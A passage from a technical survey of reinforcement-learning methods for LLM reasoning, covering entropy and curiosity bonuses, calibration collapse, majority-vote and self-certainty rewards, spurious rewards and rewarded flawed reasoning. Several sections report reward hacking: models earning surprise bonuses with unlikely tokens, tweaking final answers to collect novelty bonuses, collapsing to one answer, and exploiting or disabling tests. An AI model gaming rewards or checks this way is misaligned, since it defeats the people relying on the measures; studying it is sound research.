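Total entropy also doesn't distinguish variety among right answers from variety among wrong ones. Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup (2026), in *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization*, compare two policies that are each right half the time. One gives its two right responses probabilities of 0.49 and 0.01 and its two wrong responses 0.25 each. The other gives its right responses 0.25 each and its wrong responses 0.49 and 0.01, so 98% of its errors are the same response. Both have an entropy of 1.09 and would earn the same bonus. In their experiments, GRPO with an entropy bonus kept its entropy high but had low pass@k on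 the in-domain tests. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) similarly found that an entropy bonus raised entropy without reliably improving exploration.

The size of the bonus is also hard to set. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) shows that a bonus can push a policy towards choosing tokens uniformly at random. Most of a large vocabulary is irrelevant at any given step. In a vocabulary of 150,000, at least 140,000 tokens must have probabilities of 1 in 10,000 or less. Entropy rises fastest when probability moves to the least likely tokens.

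An adaptive bonus avoids part of this problem by switching on only when entropy falls below a chosen level. In the Qwen2.5-Math-7B experiments, training with such a bonus kept entropy at 0.31 and gave an average accuracy of 45.4% on five mathematics and science benchmarks. Plain GRPO averaged 45.0% with an entropy of 0.018. The model could evidently improve without becoming almost deterministic.

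DAPO raises the upper clipping limit, which preserves variety without an exploration bonus. When Jin, Gao and colleagues raised only that limit, from 0.2 to 0.28, entropy ended at 0.54, higher than before training, and average accuracy was 44.0%. The change helps rare correct answers become more likely but adds no penalty for confident wrong ones.

### A bonus for surprising responses

Dai and colleagues proposed Curiosity-Driven Exploration (CDE), which bases the bonus on the response the policy actually sampled. For a response $o$ of $T$ tokens to a question $q$, they measure surprise as

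$$B = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(o_t\mid q,o_{<t}).$$

This is the logarithm of *perplexity*, a standard measure of how unlikely a text is under a model. If the tokens have a typical probability of 0.95, $B$ is 0.05. At 0.8, it is 0.22. The reward becomes

$$\tilde r = r + \omega_t \min\!\Big(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\ \alpha B\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ scales the surprise, $\kappa$ sets a cap on the bonus, and $\omega_t$ is a weight that falls during training. The GRPO experiments used $\alpha = 1$ and $\kappa = 3$, so the bonus before weighting is at most a third the size of the original reward. For a reward of 1 or −1, a response reaches the cap when its typical token probability falls to about 0.72.

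Suppose a group of eight contains two of each kind of response in the table below, and $\omega_t$ is 1. Without the bonus, every advantage would be +1 or −1.

| Response | Typical token probability | Advantage if wrong answers score −1 | Advantage if wrong answers score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, confident | 0.95 | +0.91 | +0.84 |
| Right, surprising | 0.80 | +1.08 | +1.14 |
| Wrong, confident | 0.95 | −1.08 | −0.99 |
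| Wrong, surprising | 0.80 | −0.91 | −0.99 |

When wrong answers score −1, CDE penalizes confident mistakes more than hesitant ones. When they score 0, the cap on the bonus is also 0, so wrong answers get no bonus and CDE treats both kinds of mistake alike. The choice between 0 and −1 makes no difference to plain GRPO.

Dai and colleagues prove a theorem about this for rewards of 1 and −1. They consider a single update that maximises the expected reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from the current policy. The best new policy multiplies each response's probability by $\exp(\eta\tilde r)$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Two right responses have the same original reward and the same rescaling, so only their bonuses can change the ratio of their probabilities. The same is true of two wrong responses. It follows that:

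- among right responses, those with higher perplexity gain relatively more probability;
- among wrong responses, those with lower perplexity lose relatively more.

Responses above the cap are tied. The theorem doesn't compare right responses with wrong ones, and the bonus penalises a confident right answer in the same way as a confident mistake.

The bonus also differs less from an entropy bonus than it seems to. The average surprise of whole responses sampled from the policy equals their entropy. Without the cap and the division by length, rewarding surprise would on average push the policy in the same direction as rewarding that entropy. CDE mainly adds control over how large a bonus any one response can receive, and for how long.

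### Results of Curiosity-Driven Exploration

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 300 steps on DAPO's 17,000 mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per problem:

| Test | GRPO | GRPO with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, accuracy | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| AMC 2023, accuracy | 63.6% | 67.8% |
| AIME 2024, accuracy | 20.8% | 23.3% |
| AIME 2025, accuracy | 21.0% | 23.5% |
| Average accuracy | 48.2% | 50.6% |
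| AIME 2024, pass@16 | 41.9% | 48.5% |
| AIME 2025, pass@16 | 39.2% | 42.5% |

The improvement is consistent but modest. The 6.6-point rise in pass@16 on the 2024 AIME means two more of the 30 problems were solved, and the paper does not report how much the results vary across repeated training runs.

The gain also depends on withdrawing the bonus. With a constant bonus weight, average accuracy was 48.2%, the same as for plain GRPO, and pass@16 fell on all three competitions. A linear decay gave 48.7%, a cosine-shaped decay 49.7%, and a strong bonus followed by an abrupt drop 50.6%. Dai and colleagues compared these schedules on the same benchmarks they used for their main results, so the best one may look better than it is.

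CDE also has a version for PPO, which trains several value estimates on different parts of the data and adds a bonus where they disagree. Average accuracy rose from 46.5% to 48.6% with 16 estimates, but only to 46.6% with two.

### Calibration collapse

Dai and colleagues plotted the average perplexity of correct and incorrect responses in each training batch to see how the bonus affected confidence. Early in plain GRPO training, correct responses had lower perplexity, meaning the model was more confident in them. The gap then shrank until it disappeared, which they call *calibration collapse*. With the bonus, the gap lasted throughout training.

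Jin, Gao and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. GRPO made the model assign higher probabilities to both right and wrong responses, and the gap between them narrowed. When they kept GRPO but varied the entropy term, overconfidence was worst with a reward for low entropy, milder with no entropy term, and milder still with entropy bonuses of 0.001 and 0.002. This is good evidence that an entropy bonus can reduce overconfidence, even though it doesn't depend on whether an answer is right. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) also found rising confidence in wrong responses, and attributes it to the clip, the KL penalty, and giving every token in a response the same advantage.

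The evidence that CDE prevents calibration collapse is limited. The September 2025 version of the paper plots perplexity for only one 4-billion-parameter model and does not report expected calibration error (ECE). The ICLR 2026 version emphasizes the problem more, and its abstract describes models that stay "confident in their generations regardless of correctness".

Perplexity is also a poor measure of confidence in the final answer. In a 1,000-token response, lowering the probability of a one-token answer from 0.99 to 0.01 raises $B$ by only 0.005. Slightly unusual wording throughout the response could raise $B$ far more. If wrong responses have higher perplexity than right ones, the model may therefore be writing right solutions in more familiar language rather than doubting its wrong answers.

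### Hacking the bonus

A bonus for surprise creates a new way to earn reward without solving the problem. If wrong answers score −1 and the bonus has no cap, a string of unlikely tokens with a typical probability of 0.08 would have a $B$ of about 2.5 and score +1.5, more than a confident right answer. Dai and colleagues describe such unlikely but poor responses as reward hacking. With the cap and $\omega_t = 1$, the same string scores at most −0.67.

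The cap doesn't completely remove the incentive. If every answer in a group is wrong and scores −1, the most surprising one still gets a positive advantage. A model could also get the bonus on right answers by phrasing them oddly. Reducing the weight later in training limits both problems, which may partly explain why a constant bonus didn't help.

Counting past responses is an alternative to measuring surprise. Dai and colleagues tried this before CDE. They turned each response into a short code and rewarded rare codes, but most responses got the same or neighbouring codes. Song and colleagues counted final answers instead, because even with many samples the untrained models gave fewer than 50 different answers to a question on average. The bonus for an answer the model has given $N$ times to a question is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the fourth occurrence gets half the bonus of the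 first.

The model could earn this bonus by repeating the same solution and changing only the final number. To prevent this "bonus hacking", Song and colleagues mask the final answer during the update, so training changes only the reasoning that led to it.

With this protection, the bonus helped Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B solve more training questions, but it didn't reliably improve test results. The researchers suspect that returning to wrong answers did harm, since one rejection by the checker is enough to show that an answer is wrong. They got better test results by subtracting a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer the model has given 100 times gets −0.4 instead of +0.1. When every answer in the group is wrong, plain GRPO gives no signal, but the adjusted bonus can still push the model away from a habitual mistake, though it can also reinforce a new wrong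 answer.

Another variant penalises answers that repeat within the current group. If six of eight rollouts agree, each of the six loses 5/8 of a point, before weighting. The penalty raised the average number of different answers in eight samples from 4.8 to 5.4 on questions the model hadn't solved, and left it at 2.3 on solved questions. The wider gap should make agreement between samples a better sign of a right answer, though Song and colleagues didn't measure calibration.

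### Budgets and limits

*Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces MERCI, a method that estimates how familiar each step of the reasoning is. MERCI trains a second network to predict 20 random values, each +1 or −1, which are drawn anew every time the network sees a given state of the text. The network can't predict random values, so it learns their average. After $n$ visits, the average has a typical squared size of $1/n$, so large outputs indicate unfamiliar text.

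MERCI limits the bonus in three stages. It keeps only the highest-scoring tokens in each response, discards isolated ones, and removes material that doesn't help solve the problem, such as repetition, needless code and rare characters that the model produces only because they earn the bonus. MERCI also caps the bonus's effect on the advantage. The bonus can shrink a wrong rollout's penalty by only a set fraction, so the rollout's advantage stays negative. If all the answers in a group are wrong, the advantages stay at zero, which closes the loophole in CDE.

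On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MERCI raised GRPO's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 40.5% to 42.2% and its average pass@k from 65.8% to 67.4%. The paper calls the improvement in pass@k a sign of better calibration, but pass@k doesn't measure confidence.

ExPPO, a method by Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup, also preserves the sign of every advantage. It strengthens rewards for surprising right answers and penalties for familiar wrong ones, by amounts that depend on the group's success rate. Suppose two of eight rollouts are right, giving each wrong answer an advantage of −0.58. At full strength, ExPPO might change this to −0.65 for a moderately familiar mistake and −0.36 for a moderately surprising one, before a final rescaling. On hard problems, ExPPO mainly reduces the penalty for unusual mistakes, and it penalises familiar ones much more heavily only on easier problems. It had the highest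 pass@k in each of the main comparisons with GRPO and GRPO plus an entropy bonus, but the researchers measured accuracy and variety, not calibration.

More variety in the sampled answers doesn't necessarily change which answer the model prefers. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), which studies training on the model's own majority answer, notes that exploration can keep more correct answers among the samples but doesn't show how to fix a wrong majority.

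### Comparisons that measured calibration

*CARE-RFT* (2026) reports both ECE and entropy, but it constrains how far the policy can move from the reference model instead of rewarding exploration. With Qwen2.5-3B, unconstrained GRPO lost nearly all its entropy and had an ECE of 0.210. A KL constraint kept entropy much higher and reduced ECE to 0.125. CARE-RFT's own, looser constraint gave an ECE of 0.132 and allowed stronger reasoning. The paper attributes the poor calibration to the loss of entropy, which is plausible, but a constraint also preserves whatever calibration the starting model had, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of entropy.

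*Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* tests CDE directly on two Qwen2.5-Math models and six benchmarks. It measures AUROC, treating low perplexity as high confidence, and compares only answers to the same question so differences in difficulty don't affect the result. AUROC fell during GRPO training, which supports Dai and colleagues' account of calibration collapse. CDE improved it only slightly, and made it slightly worse on some benchmarks.

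The models' confidence was also less useful for choosing between answers after CDE than after GRPO. When the researchers sampled 16 responses to each AIME problem and weighted the votes by probability, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 31.7% after CDE and 33.3% after GRPO. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 16.7% after CDE and 20.3% after GRPO.

The test may not be entirely fair to CDE. The paper defines the reward for a wrong answer as 0 and doesn't say whether the CDE runs used −1 instead. If they used 0, wrong answers received no bonus, and the comparison left out the part of CDE that acts on confident errors.

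The paper's own method, CAPO, did much better on this measure. On the 2025 AIME, the larger model scored 0.79 after CAPO and 0.54 after GRPO, and its accuracy was about as high. Without division by the standard deviation, GRPO in effect maximises the average gap in log-probability between right and wrong responses. It can increase that average by widening gaps that are already large, while in other pairs the wrong response stays more probable. CAPO gives those pairs more weight. At its setting for the larger model, a pair in which the wrong response leads by 0.2 gets about 1.5 times the weight of one in which the right response leads by 0.2.

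CAPO and CDE treat unusual right answers in opposite ways. CDE gives its largest rewards to right answers to which the current policy assigns low probability, because they may be discoveries. CAPO drops right answers from training if the reference model gives their tokens a typical probability below 0.4, because they may be lucky guesses. It also drops wrong answers with a typical probability above about 0.95, because they may be nearly correct, whereas CDE penalises confident mistakes most. Neither method can distinguish discoveries from lucky guesses, because neither checks the reasoning.

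## When the model's own confidence is the reward

Exploration bonuses reward a model for being less predictable. Another line of work does the opposite and rewards confidence, without using correct answers. These methods use an *intrinsic reward*, which is computed from the model's own confidence or the agreement among its own answers. They are appealing because correct answers are expensive to collect and may not be known for the hardest problems. But if the model is confidently wrong, an intrinsic reward rewards the mistake.

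### Two ways to reward confidence

The simplest method is majority voting. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, samples a group of rollouts, treats their most common final answer $\hat a$ as correct, and rewards every rollout that gives it:

$$r(y) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \mathrm{ans}(y)=\hat a\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses the same reward and predicts that it will help as long as the majority answer is right more often than a single sampled answer.

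Other methods look at the model's token probabilities instead. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduces Intuitor, which replaces the reward in GRPO's advantage formula with *self-certainty*:

$$r(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, \pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $U$ gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The reward is zero when the model also assigns all tokens equal probability, and it grows as the model concentrates probability on a few. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give a reward of 0.43, while 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08, whether or not the most likely token is correct. Related methods reward low average entropy or a high average log-probability for the sampled tokens. The log-probability reward is CDE's bonus for surprise with the sign reversed.

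### Nine wrong answers against seven right ones

Suppose 9 of the 16 rollouts in a group give the same wrong answer and 7 give the right one. Under majority voting, the wrong answers get a reward of 1 and the right ones get 0. The mean reward is 9/16 = 0.5625 and the standard deviation is 0.496.

| Response | Rollouts | Advantage with a correct checker | Advantage with majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
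| Wrong | 9 | −0.88 | +0.88 |
| Right | 7 | +1.13 | −1.13 |

Majority voting has reversed the sign of every advantage, so the error grows because training rewards it directly. With an accurate right-or-wrong checker, a wrong answer never gets a positive advantage, and confident errors can grow only through side effects.

The vote was close, so chance matters early on. If the policy gives the wrong answer with probability 9/16 and the correct one otherwise, a new group of 16 would have a majority of correct answers 22% of the time. But the update has made the wrong answer more likely, so that probability is lower for the next group.

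### The sharpening theorem

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where this process leads. They consider an objective that combines the majority-vote reward with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ for moving away from the current policy. Let $p$ be the total probability of all responses that give the majority answer. The policy that maximises the objective gives them a new probability $p'$, where

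$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Each full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same factor. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of the wrong answer in the example would rise from 56% to 78%, then to 90%, 96% and 99%.

They prove that the probability of the majority answer converges to 1 if that answer never changes and its probability rises at every step. The policy ends up as the starting policy restricted to responses with the original majority answer. Its samples can still differ in wording and method, but they all reach that answer. He and colleagues extend the analysis to rewards based on entropy and self-certainty, which also sharpen the model's initial preferences.

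The theorem's assumptions are slightly too weak for its conclusion, since a probability that rises at every step could still level off at, say, 0.8. The stated rate of convergence also requires each update to reach the optimum, but real training moves only part of the way there. Even so, training pushes the majority answer's probability up, whether or not that answer is right.

### Accuracy rises, then falls

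He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO's 17,000 mathematics problems twice, once rewarding answers that matched the majority vote and once rewarding correct answers. On three competition benchmarks, majority voting at first matched and sometimes beat training with correct answers. Accuracy then fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. This is reward hacking, because the policy's answers agreed with each other more often without being correct more often.

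Researchers tried to prevent the fall by tuning the sampling temperature, mini-batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts for five intrinsic rewards, but training eventually degraded under nearly every setting. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

The five rewards failed in different ways. Performance declined slowly with majority voting and self-certainty. Rewarding the probability of the whole response produced very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. At 0.99 per token, a 100-token response has a probability of 0.37 and a 1,000-token response has a probability of 0.00004. Rewarding low entropy or a high average log-probability led to repetition, because text the model has just written is easy to predict. Adding 100 tokens with almost no entropy to a 100-token response roughly halves its average entropy.

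Self-certainty isn't a reliable guide to correctness within a single response. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) describes a response by an Intuitor-trained model whose average self-certainty rose from 93.74 at the best checkpoint to 101.60 at the last. In that response, the model checked its work repeatedly and still got the answer wrong.

In the worst case, a model trained by majority voting learns to give the same answer to every problem. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports a run in which Qwen3-1.7B-Base ended up answering "1" almost every time. Its average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of problems whose answer is 1. If we measure confidence by agreement between samples, the model was almost 100% confident, so its ECE would be about 0.98.

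The reasoning can stay sound while this happens. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a science run in which the model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. Every rollout did the same, so all earned full reward. GRPO can't undo this by itself, because every advantage in a unanimous group is zero.

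### One problem at a time

To see whether the early gains came from correcting mistakes, He and colleagues trained the same base model separately on each of 25 problems from MATH-500, rewarding a high average log-probability. They checked the answer the model gave when it always chose its most likely next token. After 100 passes, two answers had gone from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. On the other 22 problems, training only made the model more confident in the answer it already gave.

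The outcome depended on whether the rollout with the highest reward was usually right. On the two problems that improved, the model's default answer was wrong, but its most confident rollout was usually right.

Training on one problem could still help with another. He and colleagues chose six problems where the highest-reward rollout was mostly wrong, and trained the model on each one separately. Its answers to two other problems went from wrong to right, while it grew more confident in its mistakes on the training problems. Benchmark accuracy can therefore improve while a model becomes more confident in some of its errors.

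The number of training problems also mattered. Every run used 600 steps of majority voting, but training was stable on 32 or 128 problems and led to reward hacking on 512 or more. The results for 32 and 512 problems held across three random seeds. With 32 problems, the policy's KL divergence from the reference model reached only 0.057, about half the figure for 512. He and colleagues suggest that the model memorises answers to a small set without changing its general behaviour.

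### Wrong labels that feed on themselves

Majority voting produces both right and wrong labels, so the collapse might come from the wrong ones or from sharpening in general. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) separated these causes by training three Qwen3 models on mathematics with correct answers, with all the majority labels, and with only the correct majority labels. Training on all the majority labels improved performance at first, but performance then deteriorated quickly. Training remained stable when the wrong labels were removed.

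The share of correct labels had been falling before accuracy dropped sharply. A wrong majority makes the wrong answer more common, so the next majority is more likely to be wrong. This experiment is good evidence about the cause, but it isn't a remedy because finding the wrong labels required the correct answers.

Wang and colleagues' practical method, CARE, uses *active label acquisition*, in which the trainer chooses a few problems and acquires correct answers for them. They measure the value of a label by how much it would change the group's advantages. This value is $\lVert A-\tilde A\rVert_2$, the length of the difference between $A$, the list of advantages under the correct answer, and $\tilde A$, the list under the majority answer.

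In a group of 16 where nine rollouts share a wrong answer, this value depends on the other seven:

| The other seven rollouts | Value of the correct label |
|---|---|
| All right | 8.0 |
| One right, six wrong in other ways | 6.4 |
| All wrong in other ways | 4.0 |

The correct label helps most in the first group because it reverses every advantage. In the last group, it only removes a harmful update, because the true advantages are all zero.

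CARE has to estimate this value before it has the label. One small classifier predicts whether the majority answer is right, using signals such as response lengths, the spread of answers and the model's internal activations. A second predicts how much a correction would change the advantages. CARE trains on the majority labels that it predicts are correct, obtains correct answers for the doubtful problems where they would be most valuable, and drops the rest. With correct answers for 20% of the problems, it consistently beat TTRL on mathematics and logic and came much closer to the results of training with every answer supplied. Training still collapsed when the researchers selected problems at random or by the spread of answers.

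### How collapse spreads between problems

The sharpening theorem treats each problem separately, so it predicts a different fixed answer for each one. It doesn't explain why a model would answer "1" to all of them, or why small training sets are safer. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) attributes both to the parameters that problems share.

Ding's setup has $N$ problems with two possible answers each. The model's preference on each problem has one part specific to that problem and another shared by all problems, such as a general bias towards one answer. Each specific part gets only $1/N$ of the training, so it takes longer to settle as $N$ grows. Every problem trains the shared part, so its growth rate doesn't depend on $N$. In a large training set, a small shared bias has time to grow and dominate the model's preferences before the model settles on separate answers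 to each problem.

This gives a critical number of problems, above which the model collapses to one answer:

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,G(a)}$$

Here $\delta$ is the size of the initial random bias, $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared part, and $G(a)$ shrinks as the starting confidence $a$ rises. With three samples per problem, $G$ reaches zero when the model already gives its preferred answer 79% of the time, and collapse no longer occurs. In simulations with $\lambda = 0.1$ and a starting preference of 62%, the critical number was about 536. Raising the preference to 73% would increase the predicted number about ninefold.

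The figure of 536 is close to He and colleagues' threshold only by coincidence, since Ding chose $\lambda$ for the simulation and didn't measure it in a language model.

Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, to determine whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. In one version, swapping the two halves always reversed which answer the model favoured, so any shared push towards one answer cancelled out. That version never collapsed, but nearly every run did when Ding added a strong shared bias back in. This supports the proposed cause, although predictions based on the untrained network identified the more likely outcome in only 71% of cases and underestimated how often runs would collapse.

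A bonus for keeping answers varied across the batch stopped the network from giving the same answer every time, but accuracy still fell to chance. Its answers were balanced and confident but followed a pattern unrelated to the task. A developer who watched only for a single repeated answer would miss this failure.

### Why random rewards can raise scores

Some models improve even when the reward contains no useful information, so early gains from intrinsic rewards don't prove that confidence contains any. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps under several rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

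| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, percentage points |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| A common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance alone, with probability 0.5 | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The gains from incorrect and random rewards mostly disappeared on Llama and OLMo models, where accuracy stayed flat or fell. Even for the Qwen model, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage on the 2025 AIME, whose problems were written after the model's training data cutoff.

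Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to a habit the model already had. On MATH-500, the untrained model wrote Python-style code in 65% of its solutions, although it couldn't run the code. It got 60.9% of those solutions right and 28.0% of the others. Training with any of the spurious rewards raised the share of solutions with code to about 90% or more. If accuracy with and without code stayed the same, moving from 65% to 90% would add about 8 points, and using code every time would add 11.5. More frequent use of code therefore can't explain the whole 21.4-point gain unless the solutions also improved in other ways.

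Data contamination is another possible explanation. If the model saw benchmark problems during its initial training, almost any further training might bring out the remembered answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tests this with newly generated arithmetic problems that Qwen2.5 couldn't have seen, and finds that only accurate rewards steadily improved its performance on them. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorised answers inside the network, but it counts any question that changes from wrong to right during training as leaked. This assumes much of what the paper is trying to explain.

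### The dispute over clipping

A random reward is unrelated to the response, so the updates should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues argue in their 2026 revision that GRPO's clip prevents this. As the DAPO researchers had noted, the clip's upper limit doesn't restrain tokens that are already likely. The lower limit still does, so after a low reward, the clip stops pushing down a token that started at a probability of 0.85 once it falls below 0.68. Over several updates on the same batch, the clip therefore blocks some decreases in the probability of likely tokens but no increases, and they become likelier. In Qwen, these tokens include the start of a code solution.

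Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared algorithms on the same kind of random reward. RLOO and REBEL, neither of which clips its updates, left accuracy about where it started. PPO and GRPO changed it considerably, but with GRPO it rose under one random seed and fell under another. In a simple test with two equally good options, GRPO moved the policy towards whichever option it had favoured at the start. These results support the idea of a bias towards likely choices, but not that the bias reliably improves accuracy in mathematics.

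In *Exploration vs Exploitation* (ICLR 2026), Chen, Li and colleagues dispute that clipping causes the gains. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with and without clipping. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens.

They also calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because it compares only their sizes, not their directions. Under random rewards, the ordinary part averages out to zero, so a much smaller correction in a consistent direction could still matter over many steps.

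Their own explanation is that random rewards harm stronger models less. In a group of $G$ rollouts with $n$ right answers, random rewards reduce the right answers' total advantage by an average of $n(G-n)/G$, before division by the standard deviation. For a group of 16, this reduction is 4 when half the answers are right and 0.94 when 15 are. But a correct checker would have given the right answers exactly that much advantage, so random rewards leave them with zero advantage on average. This can explain why a strong model's accuracy fluctuates less, but not why it would rise.

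Chen and colleagues also found gains outside the Qwen family. Averaged over six runs, a version of Llama that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs went from 66% to 74% on MATH-500, while the small Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B barely changed. They conclude that contamination doesn't explain the gains. The Qwen result suggests that contamination isn't enough by itself, but the Llama result can't rule out contamination, because the paper describes both that model's base and its teacher as contaminated on MATH-500.

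The two groups agree that clipping affects confidence. In Chen and colleagues' runs, the policy's entropy fell with clipping and rose without it. GRPO can therefore make a model more certain of its outputs even when the reward is random. Whether that certainty is justified depends on what the model tended to write before training.

### When intrinsic rewards help

Majority voting works well if the right answer is already the model's favourite. Let $\Delta$ be the probability of the right answer minus that of the most common wrong one. *Label-free steering* (2026) proves that, when $\Delta$ is positive and there are $K$ possible answers, a group of $G$ rollouts fails to pick the right one with probability at most

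$$(K-1)\,e^{-G\Delta^2/2}.$$

With two possible answers and $\Delta = 0.5$, the upper limit is 13.5% for 16 rollouts and 0.03% for 64. But if the most likely answer is wrong, sampling more rollouts makes the group more likely to select it.

Wrong labels are also less harmful than they look when their errors push the update in different directions. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* found that a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, because the rest of the batch moves the same parameters. In a test on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, reversing 20% of correct rewards at random left the expected direction of the update unchanged, but reversing the same share according to response length reduced its cosine similarity with the correct direction from 1 to 0.29.

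Training can therefore correct some wrong majorities. Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was wrong on 66 difficult MATH-500 problems. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems, it was correct on 13 of them, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. Training with correct answers as labels still worked better, raising majority-vote accuracy across MATH-500 from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for majority labels.

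These results don't contradict Ding's theory of collapse, because the runs lasted only 20 steps and the theory concerns what happens when a small shared error has time to grow.

He and colleagues recommend intrinsic rewards for *test-time training*, where the model trains on the problems it has to answer. These problem sets are usually small. Training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 improved accuracy on those problems and on the 2024 AIME, without a collapse. Accuracy on other benchmarks rose even when they trained the model on 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was almost always wrong.

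That last result offers limited reassurance about test-time training, because after 100 steps none of the majority labels on those 32 problems was right, and the model's agreement with itself was still rising. The model was learning to give wrong answers to its training problems with near-total consistency, and in test-time training those are the problems it is tested on. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise concludes that success depends critically on how reliable the labels are.

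Researchers can use majority-vote training to test whether a model is suited to RLVR before a long run. He et al. define the *model collapse step* as the point in this training at which fewer than 1% of the rewards match those a correct checker would give. Seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families reached it after 14 to 195 steps. The models that took longer to reach it also gained more from ordinary RLVR, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than training all seven with correct answers. The paper describes the test as needing no correct answers, but this is true only of the training, because finding the collapse step requires comparing the rewards with those of a correct checker.

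Several methods try to keep the benefits while breaking the loop. *Don't Peek at the Answer* leaves the answer tokens out of the update, so the reward can't directly teach the model to write "1". *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses external tools to check answers before the vote, which can stop a common wrong answer from winning. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) rewards responses whose intermediate steps already point towards their final answer. With this reward, Llama3.2-3B-Instruct reached 51.2% on MATH-500, compared with 51.8% for GRPO with correct answers. But the reward still comes from the model's own probabilities, so a response that heads steadily towards a wrong answer can score well.

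## Wrong reasoning that earns full reward

When a checker has the correct answers, a popular mistake no longer earns a reward, but a bad argument still can, because an outcome reward ignores the reasoning. A *false positive* is a response that the checker marks correct although its reasoning, or even its answer, is wrong. It can arise in three ways:

- The model reaches a right answer by unsound reasoning. For example, cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which happens to be correct.
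- The checker accepts a wrong answer. A program with a bug passes if none of the tests triggers the bug.
- The model exploits the test. It finds a way to satisfy or disable the check without solving the problem.

### From shortcut to confident error

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it also reinforces faulty shortcuts that reach the right answer. Suppose two of eight rollouts simplify 16/64 to 1/4, one by dividing the top and bottom by 16 and the other by cancelling the sixes. Training reinforces both methods, even though cancelling the twos in 12/24 gives 1/4 instead of 1/2.

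Training can correct the habit if it includes problems like 12/24 and some rollouts still divide properly. But if all eight rollouts cancel the twos, GRPO makes no correction, and the model's confidence in its wrong answer, measured by agreement between rollouts, is 100%.

A calibration reward doesn't solve this, because it compares the model's stated confidence with the checker's verdict. If 60% of a model's answers are right and the checker wrongly accepts another 15%, RLCR rewards a stated confidence of 0.75. When wrong reasoning reaches the right answer, high confidence is justified on the training problems, where the shortcut works. The model is overconfident if it stays just as confident on problems where the shortcut fails.

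### Miracle Steps

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined how often wrong reasoning earns full reward. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 200 steps on about 9,000 mathematics problems, using PPO instead of GRPO but with the same right-or-wrong reward.

They then collected four responses to each of 170 problems from four benchmarks. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro reviewed the responses and drafted a list of ways in which flawed reasoning had led to right answers. Four annotators with advanced training in mathematics checked each response against this list and described any flaw that didn't fit. The result was six types of flaw:

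| Flaw | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by $x$ without checking that $x$ isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Tests a rule on 1, 2 and 3, then asserts that it always holds | 21 |
| Miracle Steps | Writes the right result after confused working that doesn't lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be true in the case that matters | 18 |
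| Irrelevant errors | Gets −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

In one Miracle Step, the model set up a wrong equation, solved it to get −827, and wrote on the next line that $x$ was 73, the correct answer.

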